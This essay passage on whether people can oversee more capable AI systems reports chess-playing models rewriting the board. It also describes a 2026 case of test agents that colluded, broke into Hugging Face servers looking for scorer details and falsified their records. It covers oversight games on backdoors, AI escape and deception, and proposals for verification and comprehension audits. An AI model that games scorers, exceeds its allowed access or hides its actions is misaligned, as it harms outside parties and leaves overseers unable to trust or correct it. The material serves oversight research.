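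David Joerg of Chess.com told Klein that the models were just being literal, and that people who want AI to follow rules should state them. This is a fair point about the word "cheat", and the hint about Stockfish's strength seems to have encouraged the behaviour. But people who ask for a game of chess don't normally have to forbid rewriting the board, and an overseer who relied on stated rules would have to anticipate every way around them. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, quotes the researchers' view that AI systems are not yet in a position to take over as they do in the *Terminator* films.

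### The Hugging Face break-in

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, investigated with Redwood Research, a safety organisation. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had told them to attack anything outside the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

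Even the investigators misjudged the agents' motive at first. Cotra had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). But the agents had worked out within hours how to produce an answer to any task in the test. They wrongly believed that OpenAI's automatic scorer would also check whether they had found the answer by the intended method, so most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI states in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the attack didn't improve the agents' scores at all.

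This is an awkward case for Vingean uncertainty. People knew the agents were trying to pass a test, and could have predicted that they would try hard. But only someone who knew about the agents' mistaken belief could have predicted that this would lead them to another company's servers.

Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, which may have made them more likely to do it here.

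OpenAI's staff hadn't expected agents with different tasks to form a group, or to work for it to their own detriment. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task so the others could learn how the scorer behaved. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. They were trying to fool the scorer, but an overseer reading the same records could also have been misled.

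The scale of the test also made the overseers' job harder. With tens of thousands of agents trying, even a very unlikely discovery becomes probable. Once one agent had found a way to leave messages, every agent that came across them could use the same method.

This doesn't look like a plan too deep for people to follow, as an endgame table's 549-move win is. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May and had also seen agents reach the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the test continue. In early July engineers rebuilt the service the agents had been misusing, which happened to erase their messages. The people in charge didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. The agents had a new message board by 8 July.

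The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). So the overseers had much of the evidence but didn't connect it in time. Afterwards, three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and worked out much of what had happened, although they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable.

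The agents' cooperation is some evidence that many copies of an AI system can coordinate quickly against people's wishes. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But the agents needed to send messages to coordinate, and overseers could have read them. The agents also sometimes ignored each other's requests or got in each other's way.

OpenAI was running these models with weaker safeguards than its public products have and letting some of them reason for much longer, so the incident isn't a fair sample of how AI agents normally behave. The company still calls it a "warning shot" and expects other developers' models to be capable of the same soon. Cotra goes further, judging it more than halfway to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. That estimate can't be checked against any scale. Cotra argues more persuasively that these agents made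 little effort to hide from people and could have made much more.

### Which abilities have carried over?

Programs built for a single game have mastered bluffing, fast battles and, to a lesser degree, alliances. General-purpose models can out-argue experts when people agree to listen, and can break into real computer systems when nobody stops them. All these successes came within hours or days, and people could usually understand the methods afterwards.

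There is much less evidence about how AI systems do in contests that last months against people who know they are competing. The shop and the trading accounts were small, and their first results came from models that are now out of date. The forecasters had no opponent trying to mislead them, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been doing so for days before their own developer noticed.

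## Can a weaker overseer still check a stronger system?

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in worked out much of what had happened, but only after the agents had acted. An overseer would rather find any faults in a plan or program before anyone uses it. That may be possible even when a far more capable system produced it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a lot of trial and error. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in a minute, without trusting that person or knowing how they found it. Confirming that 8,053 has no such pair is harder, because you would have to rule out every prime divisor up to 89. Overseers often face this harder kind of claim, for example that a program contains no hidden flaw.

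### Proofs that a machine can check

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A blog post, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), points out that the company released two versions at once, one for people to read and one in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program checks that each step of a Lean proof follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps.

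To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, for example, you can write them as 2m and 2n. Their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n), which is even by definition. Lean checks each of these steps, and it would check a million steps the same way even if nobody could follow them. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof. So it doesn't matter whether the author was a careful mathematician or an AI system trying to get a false claim accepted.

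AI-written proofs were much harder to check when they came only in ordinary prose. In February 2026 OpenAI shared its models' attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems from leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the attempts were hard to verify without expert review. Even after hearing from experts, the company said only that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct.

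In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Few people could have refereed them all, because the problems come from fields as far apart as group theory and lattice cryptography (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that mathematicians can confidently build on a result checked in Lean, wherever it appeared.

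People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Goldbach's conjecture, for instance, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose an AI system slipped in a definition that counted every odd number as prime. The statement would then be trivially true, since any even number n equals (n − 1) + 1, and Lean would accept the proof. A mathematician could catch this by reading the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

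### Plans have no proof checker

Programmers can use the same approach for some software. For example, they can state precisely that a sorting program must return every item in order, and then prove that it always does.

Suppose an AI system advises a company to close a profitable factory and buy a smaller competitor. To check this advice the way Lean checks a theorem, someone would first have to define success, which could mean profit next year, profit in ten years or keeping the staff. They would then need premises about customers and rivals that nobody can prove. Trying the plan wouldn't show whether the advice was good either, because luck affects the result and the company can't see what would have happened otherwise.

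Some parts of research produce results that are easy to check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests giving AI systems, even untrusted ones, tasks whose result is a number that anyone can verify, such as how well a model resists jailbreaks. People would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving and judge whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models, which nobody can measure before those models exist.

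AI systems already judge research ideas fairly well when an experiment can test them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, sometimes more accurately than human experts. But a benchmark is a looser check than Lean, because a system can often raise its score without doing what people wanted. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's newest flagship model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

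Presentation can also mislead people who judge a proposal without testing it. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success. An overseer who judged proposals by how professional they looked would therefore overrate the AI's work. But the experts' ratings are also forecasts, and nobody has carried out most of the proposals.

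### Ability between a floor and a ceiling

When no mechanical checker exists, a weaker judge has to face the stronger system directly. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the overseer's chances in such contests depend on the gap in ability between the two. Scalable oversight means methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable systems.

They gave each language model a general rating, g, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Each model also had separate Elo ratings for playing the overseer and the system under oversight in a particular game. They proposed that general ability raises a game rating only between a floor, g₁, and a ceiling, g₂:

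game rating = E₁ when g is below g₁

game rating = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

game rating = E₂ when g is above g₂

Here E₁ and E₂ are the lowest and highest ratings in the game, and α is the number of points the game rating rises for each point of general rating between the floor and the ceiling. Suppose the floor is 1,000, the ceiling is 1,200, E₁ is 800 and α is 1.5. A model with a general rating of 1,100 then has a game rating of 800 + 1.5 × 100 = 950. At a general rating of 1,200, the game rating reaches its maximum of 1,100, so a model with a general rating of 1,400 plays no better. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, so an ordinary adult can draw with a superintelligence.

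Engels and colleagues tested the formula on a game in which two players take turns raising a shared count by 1, 2, 3 or 4, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player can win by leaving the count at 1, 6, 11 and 16, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can bring the total of the two moves to 5. The researchers asked language models to write programs that play this game. The weakest models' programs were about equally bad. Stronger models' programs improved with ability until the models found the winning strategy. The formula fit less well among weaker models, perhaps because ability was measured with Chatbot Arena votes, which partly reflect which answers people like.

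### Four oversight games

The researchers then had models play four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third chooses between them. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret enemy among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeds.

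The table's last column gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the system is 400 points above the first overseer on the general scale.

| Game | What greater general ability did | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Improved judges but not debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Improved both sides, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Improved both sides, attackers faster | 10.0% |
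| Wargames | Improved monitors but not escapers | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, so it is weak evidence that debate is the safest method. Debate does have an advantage, because the opposing debater can point out a flaw that the judge would otherwise have to find. Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies in which weaker judges became more accurate after hearing from stronger models. In their own experiments, more capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, while debaters gained little from being more capable. On the fourth set, ability made little difference for either judges or debaters.

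The games differ in who has the advantage at equal ability and in how much each side gains from greater ability. In Wargames, only the monitors gained from greater ability, so their low estimated success must come from starting well behind. In Backdoor Code, the inspectors started ahead, but attackers gained more from ability because the more capable ones wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Even the strongest attackers did little better than 50% against the weakest inspectors, so the estimate of 10% seems to depend on extending the trend to untested models.

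The Mafia figure is worse than it looks. If the villagers ignored the conversation and eliminated someone by lot each day, they would catch the enemy in about 38% of games that open with a day. They have a 1 in 6 chance on the first day. If they miss, they lose one villager to the vote and another at night, which leaves a 1 in 4 chance on the second day:

1/6 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 0.375

If the game opens with a night, the figure is 47%. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win any of the games except Debate, but this doesn't seem true of Mafia. Against a much better liar, villagers might do better to ignore what players say and draw lots to decide whom to vote out, just as a weaker player in matching pennies can protect themselves by flipping a coin to choose each move.

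### Oversight in steps

The success rates in the table are for an overseer who can work in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game. The table shows what happens when people divide a 400-point gap into equal steps, first in a game that favours neither role and then in one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able.

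| Number of steps | Neither role favoured | Overseer favoured by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

In the even game, every extra step lowers the overseer's chance of success, because the overseer is more likely to lose than win each one. In the favourable game, two steps are better than one, but four give the overseer too many chances to fail. Stepwise oversight can therefore help only when the overseer already has an advantage.

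The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent and that a model that passes a check is trustworthy. If the first check missed a hidden motive, the overseer in the second step could be working against people. Repetition adds to the risk. If each round had a 10% chance of failing, and one failure meant losing control for good, the chance of still being in control would fall below half after seven rounds.

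The study by Engels and colleagues is more useful for showing what makes a good oversight method than for estimating the chances of controlling a future system. They told the models to role-play deception instead of training them to want something, and they acknowledge that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out. In Wargames, the story sometimes mattered more than the strategy. The narrator introduced the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts, and weak and strong models tried much the same tricks. Many of the backdoors were obvious to people, while a real attacker could spread a flaw over several files. Debaters could also cooperate to fool the judge instead of exposing each other.

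### Two games of deception chess

Two chess games in 2023 tested a similar problem with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested the experiment as a model of researchers who rely on AI advice that may be dishonest. A weak player faced a computer opponent while three stronger players gave advice. One adviser wanted the player to win and two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which. They discussed each move in an online chat, and the player made the final decision.

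In the first game, the organiser estimated the player's and advisers' American chess ratings at very roughly 800 to 1600, and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. The player won, but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

This happened because the liars gave mostly good advice to gain trust, and because the honest adviser made mistakes. When the honest adviser recommended an active queen move, one liar warned that it could get the queen trapped and was probably a plot. The player chose a quieter move, which a chess engine later confirmed was better. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this too suspicious. The other liar kept recommending the same poor king move, thinking that backing down after defending it would look suspicious. The computer also made several bad mistakes,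 including giving away a pawn for nothing.

In the second game, the player was a beginner, the advisers were rated around 1900 online, and the computer had a nominal rating of 1400. The beginner lost, and the decisive mistake was taking a rook with a knight, which let White capture Black's queen. The honest adviser called the move a horrible blunder, but one of the liars recommended it, and the beginner played it at once for fear of running out of time. The beginner had also misread chess notation and hadn't realised there were two liars.

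The wider skill gap seems to have made honest advice harder to defend. The beginner couldn't follow a line of play for more than a move or two, so the honest adviser had to appeal to general principles, and the liars could do that just as well. This is a serious problem for debate, because pointing out a flaw helps only if the judge can understand why it is a flaw.

Two games are almost no evidence of how often such players would win. The chance of one win and one loss is 18% whether they win one game in ten or nine in ten. The players, advisers and computer settings all changed between the games. Nobody played a comparison game with only honest advisers, or with none, and a beginner might well have lost anyway. The advisers were rated hundreds of points above the players, not thousands. The games do show that a person can get a good result while trusting the wrong adviser, so success on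 ordinary tasks is poor evidence that someone can recognise dishonest advice.

### Can models judge safety research?

If AI systems do safety research, someone has to decide which of their proposals are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could make these decisions the way experienced researchers would. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5.

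When one of the researchers, working alone, preferred one proposal to another on the same question, a second researcher shared that preference only 53% of the time, about what chance would give. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread the text. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their scores in pairs and revise them. For judgments that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68%.

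The final test consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher about which proposal is better 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs. The other models' scores were consistent with guessing. Baig and colleagues say the small sample also makes it hard to rank the models.

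Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure and its overall score come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is worse than chance. Models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs when the researchers removed the question.

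A low score is hard to interpret because the "correct" answers are opinions, and nobody ran the research to see which proposal worked better. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. A model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally be right. But disagreement among the experts is also a problem for oversight. If a much more capable system recommended an unusual line of safety research, its overseers might have no better way to evaluate it than to argue about it.

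### More code than people can read

An overseer who could understand every line of an AI system's work may still not have time to read it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more. Another, known online as roon, described having no real choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read the first copy's output. Roon thought people had still been reading the code only one or two model generations earlier.

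These are remarks by individuals, and the companies don't publish how much code people read. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied public projects from 224 organisations, including many AI developers. They counted how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change before it became part of the project. The rate stayed at about 80% for changes with no sign of AI use. It was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight. For 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

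Most changes to these projects still get a human review, but the reviews seem to have become less detailed. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for changes without signs of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. Very roughly, reviewers wrote as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

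Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems. AI use often leaves no trace, so some changes in the "no sign of AI" group probably had AI help. Public projects may also be a poor guide to what happens inside a leading AI company, where people have better models and face more pressure to move quickly.

Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between the oversight AI development needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap because automated researchers produce more experiments and code to check, while companies may employ fewer people to check them, and those who remain lose touch with the details. Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding errors.

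Automation can also narrow the gap. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them constantly, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff. AI reviewers can read every line of those logs, but somebody then has to know that the reviewers are reliable, which is the same oversight problem again.

### Examining the developers

Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to test whether people still understand what they approve. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a student at a thesis defence. The developers have to explain how the work is designed, why they made the main decisions and how it can fail, without asking an AI system for the answers. They don't all have to know everything, but each important part has to be understood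 by at least one of them.

If they fail, the company has to pause the release of anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until they can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the whole team would have to stop releasing anything and withdraw earlier releases.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of a company's projects would fail, and auditors choose n of them at random, then

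chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, auditors need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding a failure, and with f at 5% they need 90. Random audits work for the problem Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, a general loss of understanding, but are much weaker against a single act of sabotage. If one project in a thousand contained a dangerous flaw, 17 random audits would have only a 1.7% chance of including that project. Even if they did include it, its developers might understand the project well enough to pass without having noticed the flaw.

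The audits would require developers to explain the training code, the data and the experiments, but not the weights. Developers would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry knows, because nobody fully understands trained networks and every developer would fail if this were required. A team could therefore do very well in an audit and still not know what its model had learned. Someone would have to find that out by other means, such as examining the model's internals.

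The developers might also cram for the meeting, so Bodkin and colleagues would give them little notice and ask what they understood when they approved the work. They would forbid companies from punishing individuals, since people who fear for their jobs have more reason to bluff. Making the auditors independent is harder because there are only a few leading AI companies, and an auditor that fails one may lose much of its business. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer the law to require audits and stop companies from choosing their own auditors.

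Speed may be the greatest obstacle to comprehension audits. If a company's models write code faster than its staff can understand it, the company must slow down or build systems that are easier to explain in order to pass, while a competitor that skips the audits can keep its pace. Some researchers argue for removing human inspection from AI research altogether. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be an adequate substitute. Comprehension audits are also untested at leading AI companies, so there is no evidence yet about how many teams would pass.
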